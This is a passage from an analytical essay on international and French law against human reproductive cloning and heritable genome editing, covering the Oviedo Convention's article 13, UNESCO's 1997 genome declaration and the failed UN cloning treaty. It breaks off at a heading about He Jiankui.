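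This is a good reason to keep the categories apart. To fit cloning into article 7, states would have had to drop the requirement of an attack, and probably any requirement of suffering too. A doctor with a consenting patient would then be in the same category as the organisers of a massacre. By creating a separate crime, Parliament could punish cloning severely without changing what a crime against humanity is.

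Ministers still wanted the new offence to have some of the prestige of crimes against humanity. In January 2003 the health minister, Jean-François Mattei, told deputies that it would stand between crimes against humanity and crimes against the person (reply to Claeys, *Question au Gouvernement n° 318*). He added that, like crimes against humanity, it would have no time limit for prosecution, but the final law set a limit of thirty years. In a later reply to Lecou (*Question écrite n° 10832*), the government claimed that both kinds of crime touch the foundations of human civilisation, which only asserts that cloning is comparably grave. The foreign ministry's answer shows why cloning is not a crime against humanity, but does not settle whether it deserves a thirty-year sentence.

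Brard's amendment would have faced a long wait in any case. The ministry told him that states could not hold a conference to revise the Rome Statute before July 2009. States have since added new war crimes and a definition of aggression, but article 7 still does not mention cloning.

In October 2003, the Human Cloning Policy Institute, a new group of scientists, lawyers and activists, petitioned the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan. It wanted the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion that cloning is a crime against humanity. According to Lucentini's *Group petitions UN on cloning*, the institute's director, Bernard Siegel, accepted that the opinion would not be binding but hoped it would put pressure on would-be cloners and encourage national bans. The Assembly never asked for the opinion, so the judges never had to explain how one consensual procedure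 could be an attack on a population.

### A treaty to preserve the human species

Three US-based health lawyers, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, tried to join the two ideas by calling cloning and heritable genetic changes "crimes against humanity of a unique sort". They argued that slavery and genocide became crimes against humanity because such acts affect the welfare of the whole species. Cloning and germline editing, they said, could alter "the essence of humanity itself", on which human rights depend.

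They worked on a draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species with participants at a Boston conference in September 2001. It has six short articles:

- **Article 1** would require states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy, or any other form of gestation, with embryos or reproductive cells that someone has deliberately modified in a heritable way.
- **Article 2** would require the same for cloning, by any technique.
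- **Article 3** would make states regulate fertility clinics and laboratories that use human embryos or gametes, with standards for consent, safety and ethics.
- **Article 4** would set up a conference of the member states and a secretariat to oversee the treaty.
- **Article 5** would forbid reservations, so a state could not join while opting out of a rule.
- **Article 6** defines the technical terms, and counts a fertilised egg as an embryo.

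The words "other form of gestation" would cover a future artificial womb. Unlike the French species crimes, the draft treats editing and cloning alike. It does not prohibit research on embryos unless someone tries to start a pregnancy. An earlier version had an appendix of further measures for states to consider, such as bans on transferring a human embryo into an animal and on patenting human genes.

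Annas and colleagues wrote of crimes against humanity, but they proposed two new crimes rather than asking states to widen that category: starting a pregnancy to create a clone, and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They acknowledged that no court yet treated these acts as international crimes. They would have liked the International Criminal Court to try both, but thought this might not be possible soon, and that establishing the new crimes mattered more than broadening the old definition. The French Parliament reached much the same solution two years later.

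Their claim about humanity's essence is weaker for cloning than for editing. They argue that humans are a sexually reproducing species and that cloning makes sexual reproduction optional. Annas told a US Senate committee that a clone would be the first human with a single genetic parent. Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, replied that a clone, like anyone else, has one set of chromosomes from a mother and one from a father, inherited through the donor. Annas and his colleagues objected that this reduced people to containers for their parents' genes. That may be a fair complaint about how Lewontin described parenthood, but it doesn't show that a few clones would change what other humans are.

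### Who may decide to change the species?

Under the draft convention's preamble, no individual, nation or corporation has the right to alter the species. In their article, the three lawyers compare a scientist who redesigns humans to one who designs a lethal virus. They conclude that the decision whether to alter the species belongs to "a body that is representative of everyone on the planet", and they add in a footnote that the United Nations is the only current candidate.

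The argument relies heavily on a comparison with a virus, which can kill people who never agreed to the experiment. An edited child does not obviously harm a stranger on another continent. The lawyers answer that a new kind of human could lead to slavery or genocide, so the demand for a worldwide decision depends on how plausible that prediction is.

Deciding who counts as everyone is also difficult in practice. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population, and many governments do not answer to voters. The people heritable changes would affect most have not been born.

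The proposed procedure also favours prohibition, because states would impose the ban first and anyone who wanted to lift it would have to persuade the whole world. *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (Isasi and Annas, 2003) defends this as a precaution. The rule is sensible for a change that later generations could not undo, but it might also keep a safe treatment from children who need it. The draft's supporters accepted that emergencies could change the case for a ban. Annas and his colleagues wrote that cloning might save humanity from extinction if a catastrophe made everyone sterile.

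### Why the UN cloning treaty failed

Meanwhile, governments had begun work on a much narrower treaty. In June 2001 the foreign ministers of France and Germany, Hubert Védrine and Joschka Fischer, agreed to seek a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, and that August they put the request to the UN. In December the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a committee, open to all member states, to consider a convention. Isasi and Annas describe the condemnation of reproductive cloning as nearly unanimous.

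The talks broke down over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and do not implant it. France and Germany had left it out of their proposed treaty because they recognised that a broader one could not win the consensus it needed at the UN, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The United States and many other countries wanted to ban both research and reproductive cloning. For those who believe that an embryo has a right to life, a treaty against reproductive cloning alone is seriously flawed because it would let scientists create cloned embryos provided they destroyed them. Other governments hoped that the research would lead to treatments and refused to treat it as equivalent to making a cloned baby.

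France was in an odd position, because its own bill banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. The same dispute came up in the National Assembly in January 2003. When the deputy Alain Claeys asked about reviving the UN initiative against reproductive cloning, his colleague Christine Boutin called out that it should cover therapeutic cloning too.

On 6 November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005. Fifteen states abstained and seventeen were absent. In December the UN decided to suspend the talks for one year instead. Costa Rica then led the campaign for a total ban, with support from more than sixty countries, including the United States, according to Boutin's *Question écrite n° 58110*.

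Neither side got a treaty. Instead, in March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of research cloning could read this as condemning every kind of cloning, while supporters could read "inasmuch as" as a condition that left research cloning acceptable. The declaration also asks states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, and to prevent the exploitation of women, who would have to supply the eggs. It is not legally binding, and it appeals to dignity and human life rather than to the integrity of the species.

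Isasi and Annas suggested that a cloning treaty might be unnecessary, since no country had offered to host reproductive cloning and few people would want it. So far nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. But gene-edited children have been born, and the Franco-German proposal would not have covered gene editing.

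## What does the Oviedo Convention forbid, and whom does it bind?

The Oviedo Convention prohibits gene-edited babies. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, and it came into force in December 1999. In *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, the Austrian politician Stefan Schennach calls it the only binding international framework in this field. Most of the treaty concerns everyday medical matters such as consent, privacy and organ donation. Its rule on heritable editing is a single sentence, article 13.

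### The two conditions in article 13

Article 13 allows an intervention "seeking to modify the human genome" only if it has a preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose and does not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) reprints the text.

Cloning copies a genome without changing it, and embryo screening chooses among genomes that already exist, so article 13 covers neither.

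The first condition restricts what doctors may do even to a consenting adult. It rules out genetic changes unrelated to a disease or ailment, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). A doctor who edited an athlete's muscle cells to make her stronger would breach article 13, even though the athlete's children would not inherit the change. The corresponding sentence in the French Civil Code covers only changes meant to affect descendants.

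In 2022 the Council's bioethics committee explained that "disease" means any condition that counts as one under accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification. This definition is practical, but it lets doctors change what the treaty allows. If doctors came to classify ordinary ageing as a disorder, the treaty would allow somatic editing against it without any government having voted for the change.

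The second condition depends on the word "aim". The explanatory report cites radiotherapy and chemotherapy for cancer, which can alter a patient's sperm or eggs. Article 13 allows these treatments because the heritable change is an unwanted side effect. A doctor treating cancer this way is not trying to modify the genome at all. The treaty, like the French Civil Code, also tolerates gene therapy that accidentally reaches the patient's sperm, even though the doctor giving it intends to modify a genome.

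If our doctor in Lyon edits an embryo to remove a fatal mutation, the purpose is medical, which meets the first condition. On the second, the doctor could argue, as under the Civil Code, that any heritable effect was incidental. The explanatory report leaves little room for that defence. It limits the exception to treatments with "a somatic purpose" and forbids genetic changes to sperm or eggs intended for fertilisation, whatever the reason. That passage does not mention edited embryos, but the 2022 conclusions state that nobody may use them for procreation.

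### Is an edited child a descendant?

British lawyers and ethicists have debated a similar defence for mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. In the procedure, doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* recounts that participants in the British debate described the aim as preventing the birth of a child with mitochondrial disease, but noted that later generations would benefit too. Article 13 gives no rule for deciding whether that second benefit is a further aim or merely a foreseen effect. It is also unclear whether "genome" includes mitochondrial DNA. The UK legalised the procedure in 2015 and has never signed the treaty, so it did not have to settle either point.

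Some researchers hope to edit an embryo so that the child carries the change but cannot pass it on, though no one has yet made this work. Whether article 13 would allow it depends on whose descendants the article means. The procedure is illegal if it means the parents' descendants, since the edited child is one of them, but legal if it means the embryo's. Schennach assumes it would be legal, without discussing the wording. His reading has the odd result that making the same correction in the father's sperm would break the rule, because it would alter the genome of the father's descendant.

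### The species in the rest of the treaty

The preamble calls for respect for the human being both as an individual and as a member of the human species. The explanatory report says the drafters were concerned for the individual, society and the species, and feared that genetics could put the species at risk. But the articles give the species no rights and create no offence against it. Article 2 puts the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science, and the report says this principle should guide the reading of every other article.

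Article 14 forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked hereditary disease. A couple at risk of having a son with haemophilia could therefore choose to have a daughter. According to DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine of the Council of Europe*, from a German bioethics reference centre, the treaty does not otherwise regulate embryo screening. Under the treaty, parents may therefore discard an embryo that has a disease, but may not have its genes repaired.

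Article 18 lets each state decide whether to allow research on embryos, but requires states that allow it to give the embryo adequate protection. It also bans creating embryos for research. A scientist in a country that permits embryo research could edit a spare embryo from fertility treatment and study the result, but could not create an embryo for that purpose.

Article 26 lets governments restrict some of the treaty's rights to protect public safety, public health or the rights of others, but it allows no exceptions to articles 13 and 14. During an epidemic, a government could isolate infected patients against their will, but it could not authorise heritable edits to make the next generation immune.

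Since article 13 does not cover cloning, the Council added a protocol in January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly's birth. It prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and defines "identical" as having the same nuclear genes. A clone therefore counts as identical even though the egg contributes some DNA of its own, whereas under the French Penal Code it could still be argued that this DNA makes the clone different. Schennach quotes the reasoning in the protocol's explanatory report that everyone has an interest in keeping the composition of their genes "essentially random". Bioy finds a very similar defence of chance in the French crimes, and rejects it.

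France signed the protocol on the day it opened but has not ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Twenty-four states have ratified it. The Netherlands has also signed but not ratified it, and declared that it takes "human being" to mean someone who has been born. On that reading, the protocol would not stop scientists from cloning embryos for research.

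### Which states have joined

Thirty-one of the Council's 46 member states have ratified the Convention. Schennach's figure of 30 was right in 2023, before Armenia ratified in October 2025. *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, still listed 31 parties in October 2026.

Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine and Luxembourg have signed but not ratified. Germany, the United Kingdom, Austria, Belgium and Ireland have never signed. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the Holy See helped prepare the treaty and could sign it, but none has. China, where the first gene-edited babies were born, is not a party either.

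Germany and the UK are usually thought to have stayed out for opposite reasons. Many Germans found the treaty too permissive, especially on research with people who cannot consent. As an exception, Article 17 allows research that will not benefit such a person, for example a small child or someone with dementia, if the risk and burden are minimal. A note in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine and Explanatory Report* records that Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Council's Committee of Ministers voted to adopt the text. The UK is thought to have found the treaty too strict, because British law lets scientists create embryos for research. Neither country stayed out in order to allow gene-edited babies. Both ban heritable editing under their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline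 Editing*.

A state can also join with a reservation, which excludes a provision that conflicts with its existing law. Most reservations concern bone marrow donation by children. France's, for example, lets a child donate to a cousin, uncle or aunt as well as to a brother or sister. Armenia excluded article 14, the ban on sex selection, because Armenian law lets a family with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. So a state could join without accepting that ban, even though article 26 permits no exceptions to it.

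No state has made a reservation to article 13. A new party whose law already allowed heritable editing could probably make one. Existing parties no longer can, because states make reservations when they sign or ratify. If France decided to allow heritable editing, it would have to persuade the other parties to amend the treaty, or withdraw from it.

### Enforcement

The Convention requires states to bring their law into line with it but lets them choose how. Some articles are precise enough for national courts to apply directly, while others need a statute. Each state must provide a court procedure that can quickly stop a violation or prevent a threatened one. The state must also ensure fair compensation for anyone who suffers undue damage and impose appropriate sanctions.

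The treaty sets no penalties itself. The explanatory report says only that sanctions should be necessary and proportionate, taking account of the seriousness of the offence and how it might affect the individual and society. France's position is slightly awkward because it punishes cloning severely without having ratified the cloning protocol, but has no specific penalty for heritable editing, even though the treaty forbids it and binds France. France could argue that its offences on embryo research and assisted reproduction are sufficient.

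The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can only give advisory opinions on what the Oviedo Convention means, and these cannot be about a particular case before a court. Individuals cannot sue under the Oviedo Convention. Facts that breach it can support a claim only if they also violate the older European Convention on Human Rights. The legal scholar Seatzu writes that the two conventions form a "homogeneous corpus iuris" (a consistent body of law).

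That is a weak way to protect the species. In the case of the doctor in Lyon, the parents agreed to the edit, and a healthy daughter would struggle to show that it had violated her rights. If France failed to act, the Council's secretary general could require it to explain how its law puts the treaty into effect, but could not punish the doctor.

### The re-examination of article 13

The Convention provides for regular reviews. In November 2020, two years after news of the edited babies in China, the Council of Europe's Committee on Bioethics began to re-examine article 13. In June 2021, after considering the science and the ethics, it concluded that "the conditions were not met" for changing the article. The Council's *Genome editing technologies* reports that the committee still saw a need to clarify how the article applies to research and what the three medical purposes mean.

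A successor committee adopted the clarifications in June 2022. Article 13 applies to research as well as clinical practice. Scientists may still edit genomes to gain knowledge relevant to preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, if the appropriate ethical or regulatory body approves. This permission is broad, since it includes research on the biological factors associated with diseases. The clarifications supplement the explanatory report and do not change the treaty.

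Members of the Parliamentary Assembly have been less willing to consider allowing heritable editing in the future. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) recommended that states unwilling to ratify the Convention should at least ban pregnancies with edited embryos. In September 2023 one of its committees unanimously adopted Schennach's draft recommendation, which would keep the ban even if scientists came to consider the technology safe. The draft covers only nuclear DNA, so it leaves out mitochondrial replacement.

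Schennach wrote that he was shocked by scientists who seek a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials of heritable editing. He warned that side effects might appear only after several generations and "could end up wiping out the human race as we know it". This is far-fetched if only a few families are treated, because a harmful variant would have to spread from them through eight billion people before doctors noticed it. His more ordinary worries are easier to defend. He points out that nobody can ask future generations for consent, that parents might feel pressured to accept editing, and that the rich would get it first.

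### Why did the drafters ban heritable changes?

The re-examination followed a dispute about the ban's purpose. In October 2017, shortly before a conference marking the treaty's twentieth anniversary, the philosopher Peter Sykora and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called for a less restrictive policy in *The Council of Europe should not reaffirm the ban*. They argued that the ban would prevent research into new treatments for inherited diseases. That overstates its legal effect, because scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but investors have little reason to fund a treatment that no clinic may use.

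In *The Council of Europe and the prohibition on human germline genome editing*, Baylis and Ikemoto (2017) objected to treating the ban as a precaution that could become unnecessary once the technology is safe and effective. They said the treaty rests on human rights and dignity, and that the explanatory report's comments on article 13 express fears of misuse but do not mention safety or efficacy.

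In their reply, *Germline gene therapy is compatible with human dignity* (2017), Sykora and Caplan argued that the drafters feared eugenics, and that safe treatment of a serious disease is not eugenics. They did not defend the safety reading.

On safety, the drafting record supports Baylis and Ikemoto. The explanatory report describes the deliberate production of individuals or groups with particular characteristics as the "ultimate fear". It also links its caution about somatic gene therapy to the therapy still being at the research stage, but it does not make the ban on heritable changes depend on the state of research. The report acknowledges that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best evidence of what the drafters thought.

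Still, safety was probably relevant. The drafters provided for regular reviews of the treaty, and the committee considered the state of the science when it reviewed article 13. It would have had little reason to do so if no scientific advance could matter.

The eugenics reading fits the report's words best, but it explains only article 13's requirement of a medical purpose, which already stops doctors from designing people with desirable qualities. The drafters must have had another reason to forbid heritable treatment of disease, and the report never states it clearly. The closest it comes is a remark that correcting germ cells would not cure the person who provided them. If the drafters thought of medicine as treating an existing patient, they may have believed that heritable treatment would benefit nobody.

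Sykora and Caplan reply to that by noting that the preamble says biology and medicine should benefit future generations, and a child born without a terrible disease surely benefits. This is a good argument for amending article 13, but until it is amended, a court could not ignore its plain words.

The treaty does not define dignity, so the appeal to it needs more argument than Baylis and Ikemoto gave. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust (2017), a British charity, defends the appeal by arguing that editing an embryo, or the sperm and egg before conception, brings a different person into existence. On this account, parents who edit are choosing one possible child over another because of expected quality of life, and that choice contradicts the equal worth of all human beings.

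This argument would condemn embryo screening even more clearly than editing, because screening, unlike editing, chooses between different embryos. But the Convention tolerates screening, and article 14 expressly lets parents select a child's sex to avoid disease. So equal worth cannot be what separates the practices the treaty forbids from those it allows.

These readings would lead to different laws if editing became safe. If the ban was meant to ensure safety, governments should lift it. If it was meant to prevent eugenics, they could delete the condition about descendants and keep the one about medical purposes. Baylis and Ikemoto warn that, after this change, broad definitions of "disease" and commercial pressure would widen the range of edits that clinics offer. Their worry is reasonable because the 2022 clarifications leave so much to medical classification.

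On the dignity reading, safety alone would not be enough to lift the ban. Even so, Baylis and Ikemoto mainly defend keeping it while the public debates the matter, which leaves open a broad consensus for change. Schennach would keep it regardless. *Fostering responsible research with genome editing technologies*, another article from 2017, took a middle position. It proposed discussing a few disorders, such as Huntington's disease, case by case, but opposed changing the law until researchers had assessed the possible harms and there was agreement across society.

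Schennach notes that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos, and that editing would very rarely be the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. A ban may therefore prevent few couples from having such a child, but an exception limited to those couples would also alter very few genomes.

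## In what sense is the human genome the heritage of humanity?

The human genome is the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense". Those words come from article 1 of the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted on 11 November 1997. Unlike the Oviedo Convention, the declaration is addressed to the whole world and is not legally binding.

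Earlier drafts described the genome as a "common heritage of humanity". International lawyers already used that term for the deep seabed and the Moon, where it has practical consequences. Adding "symbolic" made it much harder to argue that those consequences apply to the genome.

### The two sentences of article 1

According to the first sentence, the genome is the basis for "the fundamental unity of all members of the human family" and for recognising people's dignity and diversity. This links the biological fact that all living people are closely related to the moral claim that they have equal dignity. UNESCO's 1978 declaration on race had made the same connection, and *UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee and the Declaration on the Human Genome* (Shapiro, 2000) cites that declaration as a model. Biology was useful in arguing against racism because it showed that there are no separate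 human stocks to rank. But it is a poor foundation for equality, because a person with an unusual genome is equal too.

The second sentence reads, "In a symbolic sense, it is the heritage of humanity." A heritage is something people receive from their ancestors and pass on, but the declaration never defines "genome." Shapiro explains that the drafters wanted the term to cover each person's genes as well as humanity's total genetic material, and the information in DNA as well as the molecules. This breadth makes the sentence hard to apply, because everyone can share the information without taking anything from anyone, but the molecules are inside people's bodies.

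### How the common heritage became symbolic

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a group of about sixty experts, wrote the drafts. In 1995 UNESCO's General Conference, in which all member states sit, had already described humanity's common heritage as including the "genetic". In October 1996 the committee adopted a draft that called the genome "a fundamental component of the common heritage of humanity", according to Times Higher Education's *Protection for genome near* (1996).

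One early version went further and treated the protection of individuals as a way "to safeguard the integrity of the human species", as quoted by the French judge Byk (2000) in *A Map to a New Treasure Island*. Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code uses almost the same phrase. The similarity may not be a coincidence, because the committee's chair, Noëlle Lenoir, was a member of France's Constitutional Council. By December 1996 the draft no longer included the phrase and stated simply that the genome "is common heritage of humanity".

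Government experts examined that draft in July 1997. The text that followed, which the General Conference adopted in November, dropped the word "common" and added "in a symbolic sense". It also asked less of governments. In the December draft, states "shall undertake to ensure" respect for the principles, while in the final version they "should make every effort" to promote them. Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *UNESCO's Declaration on the Human Genome* says that saving the text took much diplomacy behind closed doors. The removal of "common" is easy to miss, and even that account still describes the genome as part of the "common heritage".

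### The deep seabed as a comparison

The fullest account of what "common heritage" could have meant for the genome is a working paper that Iulia Motoc, a Romanian jurist, wrote for the UN's expert sub-commission on human rights. Motoc (2003), *Droits de l'homme et bioéthique*, lists four features of a common heritage: no country may appropriate it, all states are responsible for managing it, they share the benefits of exploiting it, and they use it only for peaceful purposes.

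The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up institutions to put these ideas into practice. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed has to apply to the International Seabed Authority and propose two sites of equal commercial value. The Authority gives the company one site and reserves the other for the Enterprise, an intergovernmental mining company that can work alone or with developing countries. That way, countries without the technology to mine would also benefit.

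Most rich countries refused to ratify the convention because of the Enterprise. Twelve years after adopting it, states rewrote the mining rules to suit the market, removing the limits on production and the duty to transfer technology. In a 1979 agreement on the Moon, states promised to set up an international system for its resources once mining was about to become feasible, but they have never done so.

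Motoc also describes what full common heritage status would mean for the genome. No country or company could own it, and all gene sequences would be in the public domain. States would jointly decide which uses to allow, and they would share the benefits. The international community would also have to preserve the genome for future generations, a duty that is not among her four general features.

She writes that there is broad agreement that the genome is the very model of a common heritage. This overstates the agreement, since governments had removed the word "common" only six years earlier. The drafts had never proposed a genome authority, and Byk had already complained that the December draft relied entirely on individual states and mentioned no international body to manage the heritage. Removing "common" mainly took away an argument. Under the earlier wording, a developing country could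 have claimed that the genome already had the same status as the seabed and should therefore have a similar authority.

### What the other articles protect

Article 2 gives everyone a right to respect "regardless of their genetic characteristics" and forbids reducing people to their genes. If our doctor in Lyon edited an embryo, the child would have the same dignity as anyone else. Byk thinks this is hard to reconcile with article 1, and asks why the genome should matter so much to the species if it matters so little to a person's identity. One answer is that a shared genome is evidence that people belong to one family, and belonging to it does not depend on having a particular version of any gene.

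Under article 4, the human genome "in its natural state" must not give rise to financial gains. This wording leaves a lot of room for business, because a company can argue that a gene it has isolated in a laboratory is no longer in its natural state. Motoc reports that American courts and the US patent office allowed patents on isolated parts of human genes. A 1998 European Union directive also allows such patents if the inventor meets the usual conditions, but it excludes methods of cloning people or changing their germline. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable. The ruling was a large victory for opponents of gene patents, but the judges based it on American patent law, not on the idea that the genome is humanity's heritage.

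Article 11 is the firmest. Under it, practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". Shapiro says the committee had meant not to list particular techniques, because a list would soon be out of date. The most likely reason for naming cloning anyway is the news about Dolly the sheep, which came between the December draft and the experts' meeting in July.

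The restrictions on heritable changes are weaker. Under Article 24, the International Bioethics Committee is to identify practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions". *Heritable human genome editing*, an article on human rights law, interprets this as an implied prohibition and notes that in 2003 the committee saw no reason to change it. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the word "could". The drafters prohibited cloning outright, but here they chose to have a committee study the question. Byk also points out that the December draft did not prohibit germline therapy and required only a risk assessment, consent, and compliance with other rules.

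### A genome that "by its nature evolves"

Article 3 of the declaration recognises that the human genome evolves and "is subject to mutations". Because the genome is always changing naturally, it is difficult to read the declaration as imposing a duty to keep it as it is.

A rough calculation shows how fast. On common estimates, a child is born with about 70 small changes in its DNA that neither parent inherited, and about 130 million children are born each year:

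70 new mutations × 130 million births ≈ 9 billion new mutations a year

The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can change into any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible one-letter changes. If mutations were spread evenly, each change would arise in about one newborn a year worldwide. Some changes are much more common than others, though, and embryos with the most harmful ones often do not survive to birth. Still, a doctor who altered one letter in an embryo would probably be making a change that has already occurred naturally in many people.

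Shapiro confirms that the committee understood this. He writes that calling the genome a common heritage was not meant to make it untouchable, and that there was "no question of sanctifying the genome". He describes the genome as only one component of human identity.

Natural mutation does not make deliberate editing harmless, just as natural death does not excuse murder. Most new mutations have little effect, whereas doctors would choose edits for their effects, and thousands of clinics might choose the same one. A popular edit could become common in a few generations, which a random mutation could not. But since change itself cannot be the damage, any objection must be to the choice or its consequences.

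### Ownership, preservation and sharing

People who invoke the genome as heritage want three different things from it, and each would lead to different laws.

Some people want to stop anyone from owning the human genome. Motoc cites a 1999 recommendation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe that human genes should not count as inventions or be the subject of patent monopolies. A law based on this view would ban patents on gene sequences but would let our doctor edit an embryo as long as nobody patented the genes. The main objection is that companies may not invest in research without patents. Motoc accepts that some medical advances would not have happened without them, and discusses a compromise of compulsory licences, which would let a laboratory use a patented gene without the owner's permission if it paid a fee.

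Others want to preserve the genome. Shapiro says the drafters' first aim in using the term "common heritage" was to emphasise a duty to preserve "the human race and its moral values" from the risks of genetic research. The International Bioethics Committee's *Report of the IBC on Updating Its Reflection on the Human Genome* (2015) compares the genome to the monuments and natural sites on UNESCO's world heritage list, which each generation should protect and pass on. It then sets out the argument that, for this reason, doctors should not make heritable changes, as in article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. In 2023, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly also included the protection of the genome as humanity's heritage in a list of subjects that European states should debate.

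The comparison with monuments supports this argument less than it seems to, because conservators repair cathedrals, and sometimes replace damaged stones, without anyone accusing them of destroying the heritage. Removing a mutation that kills children could also count as repair. A duty to preserve would more clearly forbid edits that divided people into separate groups, because Shapiro and the 2015 report both put the most emphasis on human unity and equality.

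Developing countries have mostly wanted a share of the benefits. According to Motoc, they understood a common heritage as collective property, with a single international authority distributing the proceeds even to states that took no part in exploiting it. Rich countries disagreed. The International Bioethics Committee also supports sharing the benefits, and calls this the "unavoidable consequence" of recognising the genome as heritage. A law based on this principle would forbid companies from restricting access to genetic data and require governments to make treatments widely available.

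The claim that everyone should share in the benefits of the genome can conflict with the claim that the genome should be preserved. If doctors developed a safe heritable treatment for a fatal disease, people who want the genome preserved unchanged would want to ban it. People who rely on article 12, under which the benefits of genetics "shall be made available to all", would instead object if only rich families could have it.

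However, Byk warns that the most advanced states have sometimes used the idea of common heritage to make it easier to exploit resources. Motoc describes how researchers, often backed by biotechnology companies, collected blood and tissue from hundreds of indigenous communities, many of which saw this as "biocolonialism". If the genome belongs to everybody, a small community may find it harder to refuse such requests. The declaration partly guards against this by requiring each individual's consent to research, but it doesn't require the community's.

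The final text supports sharing better than it supports limiting ownership or preserving the genome. Article 12 and several later articles deal with access to treatment, cooperation and help for developing countries, while article 4 restricts ownership only partly. No article requires anyone to keep the genome unchanged, so the case for preservation rests on the word "heritage" and on a reference to germline interventions in a list of the committee's tasks.

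### Does the declaration have legal force?

The declaration is soft law. UNESCO's director-general, Koïchiro Matsuura, acknowledged in a 2000 brochure that it "has no binding force". The committee had considered a treaty, but according to Shapiro it feared that states would not want to commit themselves in such a fast-moving field. Byk argued that declarations appeal to governments because they can approve one knowing that no one can ever compel them to carry it out.

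In 1999, member states agreed on guidelines for putting it into practice. The guidelines recommend translations, conferences, training for teachers, ethics committees and multimedia exhibitions for young people. These measures may influence opinion, but they would not worry our doctor.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* in resolution 53/152 of 9 December 1998. The endorsement gave the declaration the political support of a body to which nearly every state belongs, but did not make it binding, because the General Assembly cannot legislate for its members in this way. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020) argues that going ahead with heritable editing would mean abandoning the restraint that this endorsement urged. The declaration does encourage caution, but it asks for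 a committee's advice on germline interventions, and a government that allowed them after a careful review would not clearly be defying it.

Principles in a declaration can become binding custom if states generally follow them because they believe the law requires it. The ban on reproductive cloning is the best candidate because so few governments defend the practice. Their failure to agree on a UN treaty weakens the case, however. The heritage sentence is unlikely to become custom because it contains no instruction for states to follow.

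A court could still cite the declaration when interpreting a vague law, for example to decide what dignity means in a dispute about genetic discrimination. It could not convict a doctor or strike down a statute based on the declaration alone. No leading judgment appears to rest on it.

### The 2015 call for a moratorium

In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR, a molecular tool for cutting DNA, on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The editing worked poorly and caused many errors. That October the International Bioethics Committee called on governments to agree to a moratorium on editing the human germline. It also wanted a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, and asked states not to act alone on heritable editing. It thought the UN should make the fundamental decisions, because a practice legal in one country is in effect available to anyone who can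 travel there.

The report is ambiguous about when the moratorium should end. In the summary, the committee calls for a halt "at least as long as" the procedures are not proven safe and effective as treatments, which suggests that the moratorium might end if the evidence were good enough. Elsewhere the committee argues that editing to enhance people would weaken respect for human equality, an objection that no laboratory result could answer. The two positions are consistent if the committee was prepared to consider heritable treatment of disease one day, but not enhancement.

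UK Human Rights Blog's *The Human Genome and Human Rights recommendations* (2015) called the proposals "aspirational and symbolic". That was fair, since the committee can only advise. States have not agreed to a worldwide moratorium or a cloning treaty. The committee also suggested updating the 1997 declaration to reflect new techniques without changing its principles, but article 1 still has its original wording.

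The safety argument for a moratorium may weaken with time. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two studies that altered human embryos with base editing, a newer method that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist not involved in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a "non-starter" but now believes therapeutic use may be possible. Scientists still see serious obstacles. UNESCO does not appear to have taken a new position on heritable editing in 2025 or 2026, and it has never specified how much evidence of safety would be enough.

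## Which states have made gene-edited babies a crime since 2018?

China and Japan have made gene-edited babies a crime since 2018. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant a gene-edited human embryo, and Japan's parliament passed a similar ban on 17 July 2026, with penalties that apply from 24 July 2027. When the first edited children were born, both countries had only official rules and guidelines, which carried no prison sentence. Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia had criminal bans well before anyone could edit an embryo with much precision.

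### What He Jiankui did

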